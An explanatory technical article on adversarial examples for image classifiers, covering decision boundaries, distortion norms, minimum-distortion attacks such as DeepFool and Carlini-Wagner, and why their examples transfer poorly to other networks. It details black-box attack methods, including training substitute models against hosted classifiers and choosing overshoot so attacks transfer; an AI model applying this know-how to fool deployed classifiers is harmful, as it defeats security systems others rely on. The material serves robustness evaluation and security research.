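# Minimum-distortion adversarial examples: why they lie close to the decision boundary and fail to transfer between models

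## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, gets it wrong. The input is usually an image, and the alteration is usually too faint to see. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two photographs of a stop sign that look identical to a person, but a neural network labels the altered one a yield sign.

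An attacker makes an adversarial image to fool one particular network. A different network trained for the same task often misclassifies it too, which is much of the reason people worry about adversarial examples. But when the attacker makes only the smallest change needed to fool the first network, the second frequently classifies the image correctly.

### From an image to a label

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale picture has one number per pixel and a colour picture has three, each running from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness) in steps called grey levels. Inception v3, a network for classifying photographs, takes colour images 299 pixels square, which makes 268,203 numbers. An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A change to the image is then a step from one point to another, with a length and a direction.

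A convolutional neural network (CNN) turns the list into an answer in stages called layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters, each a grid of weights perhaps three by three, across the image and records a weighted sum at every position. The network typically sets negative sums to zero, and a pooling layer shrinks the result by keeping only the largest value in each small block. After a few rounds, fully connected layers combine the remaining values into one score per class. For handwritten digits, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses a network with four convolutional layers, two pooling layers and two fully connected layers of 200 units, ending in ten scores. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled images until the right class usually gets the highest score.

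These final scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts the logits z₁ to zₘ of the m classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

The network's label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. If two classes have logits of 3 and 1, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 13 and 11 give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the logits matters. If the difference grows from 2 to 10, the larger probability rises to 0.99995. After that the probability can barely increase, but the difference can keep growing, so researchers tend to use logits to measure how strongly a network favours a class.

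The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two logits tie. The label changes only when an input crosses this boundary, however much the probabilities change on either side. With only two classes, the boundary is where the network gives each class a probability of exactly one half. In a space of 268,203 dimensions, the boundary is a surface of one dimension fewer, so it can only be drawn in slices. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, drew flat slices around a photograph of an anemone fish. In each slice, a closed curve around the photograph separates the inputs the network labels correctly from those outside, which it mislabels.

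If a network labels an image x correctly but gives x + δ a different label, where δ is a small change, then x + δ is an adversarial example. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

### How large is a small change?

"Small" needs a measure, and researchers mostly use two norms, which are ways of giving a list of numbers a single size. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images:

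‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value:

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

The L2 and L-infinity norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Shifting all 268,203 values by one grey level makes no visible difference, and gives an L2 norm of about 2.0 and an L-infinity norm of 0.004. Changing a single value from black to full brightness makes a visible speck, and both norms are 1. The invisible change is therefore about twice as large as the visible one under L2, but 255 times smaller under L-infinity. Carlini and Wagner accept that no such measure matches human perception perfectly, and they use both of these because earlier work did.

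Image engineers have a third habit, the peak signal-to-noise ratio or PSNR, which they give in decibels (dB). It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes on the 0–255 scale:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. PSNR is easiest to interpret when converted back into grey levels. The square root of the MSE is the root-mean-square change, which is roughly the typical change per value and equals 255 / 10^(PSNR/20). For 48 dB, that is 255 / 10^2.4, or about 255 / 251, which is about one grey level out of 255. Every further 20 dB makes the change ten times smaller.

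| PSNR | Root-mean-square change, in grey levels |
|---|---|
| 30 dB | 8.1 |
| 40 dB | 2.6 |
| 48 dB | 1.0 |
| 60 dB | 0.26 |
| 72 dB | 0.06 |

The last two rows may look odd, since ordinary image files store only whole grey levels. A typical change of 0.06 can arise in two ways. Either the researchers give the network unrounded numbers, which is common in the laboratory, or about one value in 240 changes by a full level and the rest stay the same. The difference matters because rounding an attacked image to whole numbers can remove some of the subtle changes on which the attack depends, as Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*.

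### Trying the example on a second network

An attacker computes an adversarial example on one network, the source model, and then tries it on another, the target model. The example transfers if the target model also misclassifies it, and the transfer rate is the share of examples that transfer.

Papers report the transfer rate in different ways. Liu and colleagues give the target model's accuracy on the attacked images, so the transfer rate is 100% minus their figure. If the target still classifies 13% of the images correctly, 87% have transferred. They used only photographs that all five of their networks originally classified correctly, since otherwise some of the transfers would be mistakes the target makes anyway. For targeted attacks, a stricter count requires the target model to give the wrong label that the attacker chose, but here any wrong label counts as a transfer.

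A transfer rate also describes a pair of networks, a source and a target. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) covers 60 detectors of faked images, which form 3,540 ordered source-target pairs for each attack, and concludes that transfer depends on the combination of source, attack and target.

Transfer matters mainly for security. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about a system, including its design and training data, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. The simplest way to compute an adversarial example requires the network's weights, which a company that runs a classifier on its own servers does not share. An attacker can use transfer to get around this by training a substitute model, using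 its weights to compute adversarial examples, and submitting them to the real system.

Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 how little this requires. Their attacker starts with a handful of images, for instance ten of each digit, and has the target model label them. The attacker trains a substitute on those labels, works out which small shift to each image would most alter the substitute's output, applies the shifts, and has the target model label the new images as well. After a few rounds, the substitute's decision boundary roughly follows the target's, which is enough for the attack even if the substitute is not very accurate. A network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the examples made this way. With simpler substitutes, models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. The researchers had set up all three targets through their own accounts, so they harmed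 no working product, but they had no access to the models' internals. The substitute and the target can also be different kinds of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, could each serve as a substitute for every type of classifier studied except decision trees.

If adversarial examples had a low transfer rate, meaning that those made on one network rarely fooled another, defenders could partly protect a system by keeping its details secret.

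### Transfer, and its absence

The first reports of adversarial examples found that they did transfer between models. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the change with the smallest L2 norm that would make a network mislabel an image, and they thought it natural to expect such a precise change to be an accident of one training run. To test this, they split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Examples made on a network trained on one half still raised the error rate of a network trained on the other, much more than random noise of the same size did.

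Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that two models fooled by the same adversarial example often make the same mistake. When a deep network and a much simpler classifier both misclassified an example made for the deep network, they agreed on the wrong digit 84.6% of the time. They argue that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that fools one tends to fool the others.

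Transfer is still common. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-image classifiers, reports that black-box attacks on CNNs succeeded between 75.5% and 79.0% of the time as the permitted distortion varied sixteen-fold. Distortion is the size of the change to the input, by whatever measure.

*Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics* (Li, Tondi and colleagues, 2020) reports a contrasting result from image forensics, where CNNs detect whether someone has edited a picture. The attack targeted a network that recognises median filtering, a smoothing operation, and tried to make it classify filtered images as untouched. It worked on nearly all of 500 images while changing them very little, with an average PSNR of 72 dB. When the same images were tested on a second detector with a different design, trained on the same collection of photographs,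 the transfer rate was 0.2%, or one image in 500.

Barni and colleagues had already found that most attacks on forensic networks do not transfer, but the 2013 experiments on handwritten digits suggest that the effect may not be limited to such networks. In Szegedy and colleagues' split-data experiment, the smallest-change examples transferred between 5% and 26% of the time, depending on the pair of networks. When the researchers kept the direction of each change but enlarged it from an average of 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, on a scale of 0 to 1, the range became 22% to 98%.

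The way an attack treats distortion seems to matter a good deal for whether its examples transfer to other models. A minimum-distortion attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. A fixed-budget attack takes a limit on distortion as given and makes the error as strong as it can within that limit. Both may fool the source model every time, but the minimum-distortion attack, though it looks more precise, often fails against other models.

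### Two distances that are easy to confuse

People sometimes answer that adversarial examples lie near the decision boundary, which is true but runs together two different distances.

The distance from an unaltered image to the decision boundary is surprisingly short. For 1,000 photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly, Carlini and Wagner found altered versions that it misclassified at an average L2 distance of 0.32. Spread over an image's 268,203 values, that is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 grey levels, or a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 64 dB. The true distance may be even shorter, because an attack can only show that the boundary is at least that close. In most directions, however, the boundary is much farther away. When Liu and colleagues added random noise of about 24 grey levels to their photographs, their five networks still classified between 67% and 86% of them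 correctly.

The other distance is from the adversarial example back to the boundary, and it depends on where the attack stops. If a photograph is 0.16 grey levels from the boundary and an attack stops as soon as the label changes, at 0.161, the adversarial example is 0.001 grey levels past the boundary. A fixed-budget attack can start from the same photograph, cross the boundary at the same place and continue for another 20 grey levels.

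The short distance from ordinary images to the decision boundary explains why adversarial examples are so easy to make. It cannot explain why some of them fail to transfer, since every attack on a given photograph starts from the same point. The distance from the adversarial example to the boundary is a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues also suspected this. They noted that the most popular attack software minimises distortion by design, which often leaves the attacked image so close to the boundary that a slight modification to the detector can undo the attack.

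## Why a search for the smallest change ends at the boundary

Minimum-distortion attacks work in different ways, but they all end next to the decision boundary because they search for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. This holds for any classifier whose scores vary continuously with the input, including CNNs.

### The proof

Let x be an image that the network classifies correctly, and let x + δ be the closest image that it misclassifies. Suppose that x + δ lies strictly inside the wrong region, so that some wrong class has a higher logit than the right class. Because logits vary continuously, that wrong class still has the higher logit for every image within some small distance of x + δ, and the network misclassifies all of them. Shrinking the change by a small fraction t gives the image x + (1 − t)δ, whose distortion is (1 − t)‖δ‖, which is less than ‖δ‖. If t is small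 enough, the network still misclassifies this image, which contradicts the assumption that x + δ is the closest misclassified image. The closest one must therefore lie on the boundary, where the right class ties with a wrong one.

The proof assumes that shrinking a change reduces its distortion. This is true for the L2 and L-infinity norms, but some attacks minimise L0, the number of values changed, and halving a change to three pixels still leaves three pixels changed. An L0 attack can therefore end well inside the wrong region. The smallest change can also end past the boundary when pixel values must be whole grey levels, because there may be no valid image between the boundary and the nearest misclassified one.

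The proof does not require x + δ to be the closest misclassified image. It applies to any attack that keeps shrinking its change until shrinking it further would undo the misclassification. Such an attack ends at the boundary even if it reaches a piece of boundary ten times farther away than the nearest one. This matters because the true minimum is hard to find, and real attacks usually miss it.

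Two classes tie for first place when an image is exactly on the boundary, so an attack has to end slightly past the boundary to succeed. Overshoot is the distance past the boundary divided by the distance from the original image to the boundary. Different factors determine the overshoot in different attacks.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two classes, the smallest change has an exact formula. Let f(x) = w · x + b be the logit of the right class minus the logit of the wrong class, where w is a list of weights, one per pixel, and b is a constant. The classifier is right when f(x) is positive, and the boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. To reach it, a change δ must satisfy w · δ = −f(x). A change of a given length alters w · δ the most when it points along w, so the shortest one that works is

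δ = −(f(x) / ‖w‖²) w

and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. Geometrically, the formula drops a perpendicular from the image to the boundary.

For a two-pixel image x = (0.6, 0.8) and a classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −2, f(x) = 1.8 + 3.2 − 2 = 3, so the correct class leads by 3. The length of w is 5, and the formula gives δ = −(3/25)(3, 4) = (−0.36, −0.48), with length 0.6. The new image is (0.24, 0.32), where f = 0.72 + 1.28 − 2 = 0, so the classes tie. Other directions require larger changes. Changing only the second pixel requires a shift of 0.75, and changing only the first requires a shift of 1, which would make the pixel darker than black.

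### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned this formula into an attack on real networks. Near any one image, a linear function approximates a network well. At each step, the attack computes the network's output and its gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each pixel. It then moves the image to where the boundary would be if the network were linear, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it calculates the distance to each wrong class and moves toward the nearest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that the attack usually needs fewer than three steps. In tests of their own attack, Carlini and Wagner found that the logit of the wrong class rises almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example.

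DeepFool often converges to a point on the boundary itself, where the label has not yet changed. It therefore multiplies the whole change by 1 + η, with η set to 0.02. If the steps end exactly on the boundary, the overshoot is 2%. In the two-pixel example, the change grows from 0.6 to 0.612, and the wrong class wins by a logit margin of 0.06. The logit margin is the logit of the wrong class minus the highest logit among the other classes. In the original image, the right class led by 3, which is fifty times as much.

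### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner do not head for the boundary explicitly. For a chosen wrong class t, their L2 attack looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ)

where g(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ : i ≠ t} − Zₜ, −κ )

Z stands for the logits and c is a positive constant. The first quantity inside g is the logit margin with its sign reversed. It is positive while the attack is failing and falls as the logit of class t approaches the largest of the other logits. κ (kappa) is the margin at which g stops falling. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 by default, but an attacker who wants a more confident misclassification can raise it.

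With κ = 0, g reaches zero as soon as class t's score equals the highest score among the other classes, and it stays at zero however far the image then moves into the wrong region. Past the boundary, g therefore has no gradient, and only the ‖δ‖² term acts on the image, pulling it back towards the original. If the image crosses back, g becomes positive and pushes it out again. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) describes the result as an oscillation around the point where the margin is met.

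The two-pixel classifier shows how c enters. After the image has moved a distance s straight towards the boundary, the right class leads by 3 − 5s, so the attack minimises

s² + c · max(3 − 5s, 0)

If c is 0.1, the distance term outweighs g and the minimum is at s = 0.25, so the attack fails because it stops short of the boundary at 0.6. Once c reaches 0.24, the minimum is at exactly 0.6. It stays there even if c is 1 or 100, because g is zero beyond the boundary and increasing c has no effect there.

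In a real network, a large c tends to lead the attack to a more distant part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner explain that the first steps then move the image in whichever direction reduces g fastest, regardless of distance. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the larger values produced larger changes. The attack therefore runs a binary search, with twenty rounds in their tests, for the smallest c that still works. Each success lowers c, which weakens the push away from the original image and lets the distance term draw the result closer to it. In 70% of cases the distortion was within 5% of what the best possible c would have given, and in 98% it was within 30%.

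If rounding to whole grey levels makes the attack fail, Carlini and Wagner change one pixel value at a time until it works again.

### Stopping at the first error

A simpler kind of attack takes steps in a direction that makes the error more likely and halts as soon as the label changes. It has no term that pulls the image back, but it also ends near the boundary, and it is easy to say how near. Call the last correctly classified image xₖ₋₁ and the first misclassified one xₖ. Somewhere on the straight line between them the label changes, at a boundary point p. Since p lies between the two images,

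‖xₖ − p‖ ≤ ‖xₖ − xₖ₋₁‖

The adversarial example therefore lies past the boundary by at most the length of the last step. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere along that step, the example is on average half a step past it.

The usual example is the iterative fast gradient sign method. At each step it computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. When Barni and colleagues used it against their forensic networks, they stopped once the network made a mistake, or after ten steps. They tried a range of strengths and kept the one that gave the least distortion. The strengths increased in increments of 0.01 of the brightness range (2.55 grey levels) in one version and 0.001 (0.255 grey levels) in the other.

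Against a network that detects resized images, both versions of the attack succeeded every time. The largest change to any pixel averaged 2.55 grey levels in the coarse version and 0.27 in the fine one. Each average is almost exactly the smallest strength that version allowed, so the weakest attack was enough for nearly every image. The boundary was therefore typically no more than 0.27 grey levels away. If both versions changed the images in much the same direction, the coarse one pushed them about 2.3 grey levels past the boundary, more than eight times the distance needed to reach it.

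The researchers sought the least distortion in both versions, and that overshoot came only from the spacing between the strengths. The two versions leave their images at very different depths, but they have the same name and the same success rate on the source model, so a reader who does not check the increments would have no reason to expect the difference.

### Attacks that use only labels

An attacker who can submit images to a classifier but sees only the predicted label has no gradient to follow. A small change to an image gives the attacker information only at the boundary between classes, because elsewhere the label stays the same. These attacks therefore search along the boundary.

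*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, perhaps one that looks nothing like the original. It then makes small random moves towards the original and keeps only those that preserve the error. The process is simple but takes a great many queries.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, also use the discarded moves. Their attack begins with a binary search on the line between the misclassified image and the original. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change of label, and repeats until the interval is tiny, finishing on the misclassified side. It then tries many small random changes to this boundary image and records which ones leave it misclassified. The average of the changes, with a plus sign for those that leave it misclassified and a minus sign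 for the others, estimates the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region. The attack steps in that direction, returns to the boundary by another binary search, and repeats the process. Chen and colleagues prove that with exact gradients and two classes, the method converges to a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle, as in the linear formula.

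According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), a later extension of the attack, the binary search stops when the interval is d^(−3/2) times the current distance to the original image, where d is the number of values in the image. For an Inception v3 photograph, which has 268,203 values, the interval is about one 140-millionth of that distance and takes about 27 halvings to reach. DeepFool's 2% is far larger. The binary search's precision would be lost unless the classifier accepted unrounded numbers.

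More recent label-only attacks often search over directions. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that finds the shortest distance at which the label changes in each direction, again by binary search, and then looks for the direction in which this distance is smallest. The adversarial example is the original image plus that distance in that direction, so it lies at the boundary by definition. The attack uses gradients from other networks to guess good directions, which greatly reduces the number of queries. The final image still comes from queries to the target, so the attack does not depend on an example made on another network transferring to it.

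### Moving along the boundary

Attackers who have the model's gradients can also follow the boundary. Once they have an image just past it, they look for a part of the boundary closer to the original image.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that searches for the smallest adversarial change by adjusting a limit on the distortion. Within the current limit, the attack changes the image to make the error stronger. If the network misclassifies the result, the attack lowers the limit by a small percentage; otherwise, it raises the limit. The image moves back and forth across the boundary while drifting along it towards a point closer to the original image. The percentage shrinks over the run, which damps the oscillation, and the attack returns the smallest successful change it has found. An earlier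 attack called DDN (decoupling direction and norm) works in a similar way, but only for the L2 norm.

Zhang and colleagues consider this back-and-forth wasteful. Their boundary projection attack first moves quickly to any misclassified image, without much concern for distance. It then moves along the boundary towards the original, at right angles to the gradient of the classification loss, the function that measures how wrong the network is. To a first approximation, this reduces the distortion without changing the loss. If the boundary curves and the image ends up back in the correctly classified region, a corrective step moves it out again. The attack also rounds to whole grey levels at each step, because a valid image can contain only those. On large photographs, it reached lower distortions in 20 steps than DDN did in 100.

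### Using the whole budget

A fixed-budget attack has a different goal. For a limit ε on the distortion, it solves

maximise the loss at x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

In this problem, the loss keeps rising after the example crosses the boundary, so the attack continues past it until the budget runs out or no further change increases the loss. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) calls this maximum-confidence evasion, in contrast to minimum-distance evasion. The study uses maximum-confidence evasion throughout because researchers widely accept that examples with higher confidence are more likely to fool another model.

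On the two-pixel image, the difference looks like this:

| Attack | Distance moved | Logit margin | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact smallest change | 0.600 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepFool, with its extra 2% | 0.612 | 0.06 | 2% |
| Steps of 0.07, halting at the first error | 0.63 | 0.15 | 5% |
| Steps of 0.25, halting at the first error | 0.75 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Fixed budget of 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 67% |

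All five attacks move in the same direction only because this classifier is linear. A CNN's boundary curves, so an attack that continues past it may also change direction.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between an attacker's two goals, a strong error and a small change. A stronger error requires a larger change.

An attack's name does not always show whether it searches for the smallest change. The iterative gradient sign method began as a fixed-budget attack, with ε set in advance. It becomes a minimum-distortion attack if it stops as soon as the model misclassifies the input, or if someone reruns it with smaller and smaller budgets until it fails. All the attacks in *Foolbox* (2017), the software that Barni and colleagues used, tune their own settings to find the smallest change that works. A researcher who picks a fixed-budget method from such a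 library may therefore get examples at the boundary without intending to.

### Why evaluators want the smallest change

Most of these attacks are meant to test networks, and the smallest change that alters a network's label for an image is a natural measure for that purpose. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a network's robustness at an image as the size of this change, so a network is more robust if altering its label takes a larger change.

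An attack can only overestimate the distance to the decision boundary, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed this with a network they had trained further on adversarial examples. The one-step gradient sign method overstated the benefit of the extra training and missed a loss of robustness after the first round, which DeepFool detected.

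Once an evaluator knows the smallest change that fools a network on each test image, the network's accuracy against attacks of any size ε is the share of images whose smallest change is larger than ε. As Pintor and colleagues point out, the evaluator doesn't have to run the attack again for each new ε. Plotting accuracy against ε gives a curve for each network, and these curves can cross, so one network can be more robust against small changes and another against large ones. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 defended networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found that 17 of them moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking as ε changed.

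The best current attacks come close to the smallest known changes. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, giving each the same limit on computation. They compared each attack with the smallest change that any attack had found for each image, so an attack that matched this best result on every image would score 100%. On CIFAR-10, DDN scored highest for the L2 norm, at 92.9%, and a variant of the gradient method scored highest for L-infinity, at 97.6%. No attack scored 100%. DeepFool was near the bottom, at 40.6% for L2 in its better implementation. Scores also depend heavily on the code. One gradient attack scored 90.9% for the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) in its original version and about 26% in another library's version.

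Scionis and colleagues do better by running several minimum-distortion attacks on each image and keeping the smallest change found. With 12,000 passes through the network per image, their combinations of attacks scored between 98.4% and 99.95% for L2 on 13 networks they had not used to choose the combinations, and between 99.1% and 99.9% for L-infinity.

These percentages compare attacks only with other attacks, and every attack in the pool might be missing the same closer point. Finding the true minimum distance requires an exact solver, and Croce and Hein (2019) note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that exact methods do not scale to large networks. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) compared a pool of seven simple attacks, including DeepFool, with an exact solver on networks with at most about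 80,000 weights. The pool overestimated the true L-infinity distance by an average of 4.1% for handwritten digits and 2.2% for CIFAR-10, and the error was less than one grey level for 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. These results are reassuring, but networks in actual use are far larger, and nobody has checked them this way.

These benchmarks measure the distance from the original image to the adversarial example, so an attack that stops just past the boundary can still score low if it could have crossed much closer to the original image. DeepFool's changes, for example, are often much larger than necessary, but its stopping rule still leaves the image only slightly past the boundary.

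## How a small difference between two boundaries undoes the attack

DeepFool's examples end about 2% past the source model's boundary, so they transfer only if the target model's boundary is at most about 2% farther away in that direction. Two networks trained for the same task rarely have the same boundary, even if they agree on nearly every ordinary image. Near a given image, the target's boundary may be a little farther away than the source's or face a slightly different way. The term boundary mismatch covers both differences. If both boundaries are flat, a short calculation gives the largest mismatch at which an attack still transfers.

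### The transfer condition

An image that both models classify correctly lies at a shortest distance of d_s from the source model's boundary and d_t from the target model's. The normal of a flat boundary is the direction at right angles to it, and θ is the angle between the two normals. A minimum-distortion attack moves the image along the source's normal because that is the shortest way across. If the overshoot is η, the image moves a distance of (1 + η)d_s.

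Only part of this movement brings the image closer to the target's boundary, namely its component along the target's normal, which is (1 + η)d_s cos θ. The example transfers only if

(1 + η) d_s cos θ > d_t

or, solved for the overshoot,

η > d_t / (d_s cos θ) − 1

This assumes that θ is less than 90 degrees. Otherwise the attack moves the image parallel to the target's boundary or away from it, so no overshoot is large enough to cross it.

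Suppose the boundaries are parallel (cos θ = 1), with the source model's boundary 1.64 from the image and the target model's 1.96. An attack with a 2% overshoot moves the image 1.67, which fools the source but leaves the image 0.29 short of the target's boundary. Fooling both models takes an overshoot of about 20%. The gap between the boundaries is small compared with the image's distance from either one, but it is about ten times the margin by which the attack clears the source's boundary.

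If the two models swap roles, the example transfers without any overshoot, because an attack that has travelled 1.96 has already passed a boundary at 1.64. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, note that one-sided transfer led some researchers to doubt that similar boundaries explain transfer, since similarity is the same in both directions. Under the transfer condition, similar boundaries can still produce one-sided transfer. The gap between them has the same width whichever model is the source, but only an attack on the model with the nearer boundary has to go further to transfer.

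Rotation can make the attack fail on the target even if the two distances are equal. At an angle of 60 degrees, cos θ = 0.5, so each step towards the source's boundary moves the input only half a step towards the target's, and the change must double in size before it fools both models. Small rotations matter much less, since a 2% overshoot makes up for any angle up to about 11 degrees.

The boundaries of most pairs of models will differ in both distance from the image and angle. The source here is the two-pixel classifier from the previous section, which had weights (3, 4), a constant of −2, and a boundary 0.6 from the image (0.6, 0.8). The target has weights (4, 3) and a constant of −1.7. Its correct class leads by 2.4 + 2.4 − 1.7 = 3.1 on the same image, so its boundary is 3.1/5 = 0.62 away. The cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, so the angle is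 about 16 degrees. An attack on the source has to move the image 0.62/0.96 = 0.646 to fool the target as well, which is 7.6% farther than the distance to the source's boundary.

| Attack on the source | Distance moved | Lead of the right class on the target | Transfers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact smallest change | 0.600 | 0.22 | No |
| DeepFool, with its extra 2% | 0.612 | 0.16 | No |
| Steps of 0.07, halting at the first error | 0.63 | 0.08 | No |
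| Steps of 0.25, halting at the first error | 0.75 | −0.50 | Yes |
| Fixed budget of 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.70 | Yes |

The coarse steps transfer and the fine ones do not, although both halt at the first error.

### Gradient alignment

Demontis and colleagues arrive at the same condition by calculating how much a change computed on one model raises the loss of another. They treat the target's loss as linear near the original image. If an attack moves the image a distance ε along the gradient of the source's loss, the target's loss rises by

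ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ

where ‖∇ℓ‖ is the size of the gradient of the target's loss and θ is now the angle between the two models' gradients. An attack computed directly on the target would raise its loss by ε · ‖∇ℓ‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the direct attack's effect that remains after transfer, and researchers call it gradient alignment.

For the two-class models in the study, the loss is the negative of the correct class's lead, so the target makes a mistake once the loss rises by more than the original lead. Dividing that lead by the size of the gradient gives the distance to a flat boundary, just as |f(x)| / ‖w‖ did for the linear classifier. The target therefore makes a mistake when ε cos θ > d_t, which is the transfer condition with ε in place of (1 + η)d_s.

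To test whether alignment predicts transfer, Demontis and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained each source and each target on its own 5,900 images and repeated everything ten times with different splits of the data. They compared the target's error rate under transferred examples with its error rate under a direct attack of the same size. The better aligned the gradients, the closer the two error rates were, and the correlation was statistically significant. Measuring alignment takes little computation, since it requires one gradient from each model and no attack, but an attacker who cannot see inside the target cannot compute the target's gradient.

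The gradients of large networks can be very poorly aligned. Liu and colleagues compared every pair of their five photograph classifiers and found average cosines between 0.01 and 0.04. Two random directions in a space of about 150,000 dimensions, roughly the input size of such networks, typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude. The classifiers' gradients are therefore more aligned than random directions, but still nearly perpendicular. If the target's boundary were as near as the source's, the transfer condition at a cosine of 0.02 would require a change fifty times as large as the one that reaches the source's boundary.

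That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because a gradient describes a network only in the immediate neighbourhood of one image. When Liu and colleagues drew the boundaries of all five networks in one flat slice around a photograph, the curves lined up well despite the nearly perpendicular gradients. The gradient also turned sharply as the change grew, and even moving the photograph in the direction that at first raised the probability of the right class soon led out of the correct region. On another photograph, they followed the gradient of VGG-16 and recorded the label that a second network, ResNet-152, gave at each distance. The label turned wrong early, then right again, and switched several more times, so the attack succeeded in four separate ranges of distance. A larger overshoot usually helps, but when boundaries are curved it can occasionally carry an image back into the target's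 correct region.

*Teach Me to Trick* (2025) describes a related limit on what the initial gradient can predict. It tests a source model trained to imitate other networks. The model's adversarial examples transferred especially well when the attack took a single step, which suggests that its initial gradient resembled the target's. This advantage faded with attacks that take many steps and move farther from the original image.

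### How far apart the boundaries are

The cosine and the two shortest distances are convenient for calculation, but an attacker needs only one further number, the distance to the target's boundary along the direction of the attack. For flat boundaries, this distance is d_t / cos θ, which already accounts for any rotation. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured it directly in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*.

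They trained three kinds of model on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits: logistic regression, a support vector machine (another fairly simple classifier) and a neural network with four hidden layers of 300 units. From each test image they moved in a straight line, in steps of 0.05 under the L2 norm, until the model's label changed. They repeated this in three directions:

- the legitimate direction, towards the nearest test image of a different digit;
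- the adversarial direction, which for the neural network and logistic regression is the gradient direction that the fast gradient method follows;
- a random direction, towards a randomly drawn input that the model puts in a different class.

For each direction, they recorded the distance to the source model's boundary and the distance between that boundary and another model's along the same line.

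The boundary was nearest in the adversarial direction and farthest in the random one. For most pairs of models, in all three directions, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the source's boundary. With logistic regression as the source, for example, the boundary in the legitimate direction was about 4 from the image, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of that boundary. The support vector machine was an exception. When it was the source, the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger, probably because of how the researchers' version handled more than two classes.

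For pairs of neural networks, the source's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the average gap to the other network's boundary was 0.32. These distances correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 15 and 3 grey levels across the 784 pixels of a digit image. When Tramèr and colleagues used a target that had undergone adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, the gap roughly doubled to 0.63.

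Tramèr and colleagues gave their attack a budget of 5, about three times the distance to the source model's boundary (1.64). Even if the target's boundary is always the farther one, the attack has to move an input only 1.64 + 0.32 = 1.96 to reach it in an ordinary network and 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27 in an adversarially trained one, both well within the budget. The researchers conclude that adversarial training barely moves the boundary, and that an attack needs only slightly more than the minimum distortion to transfer.

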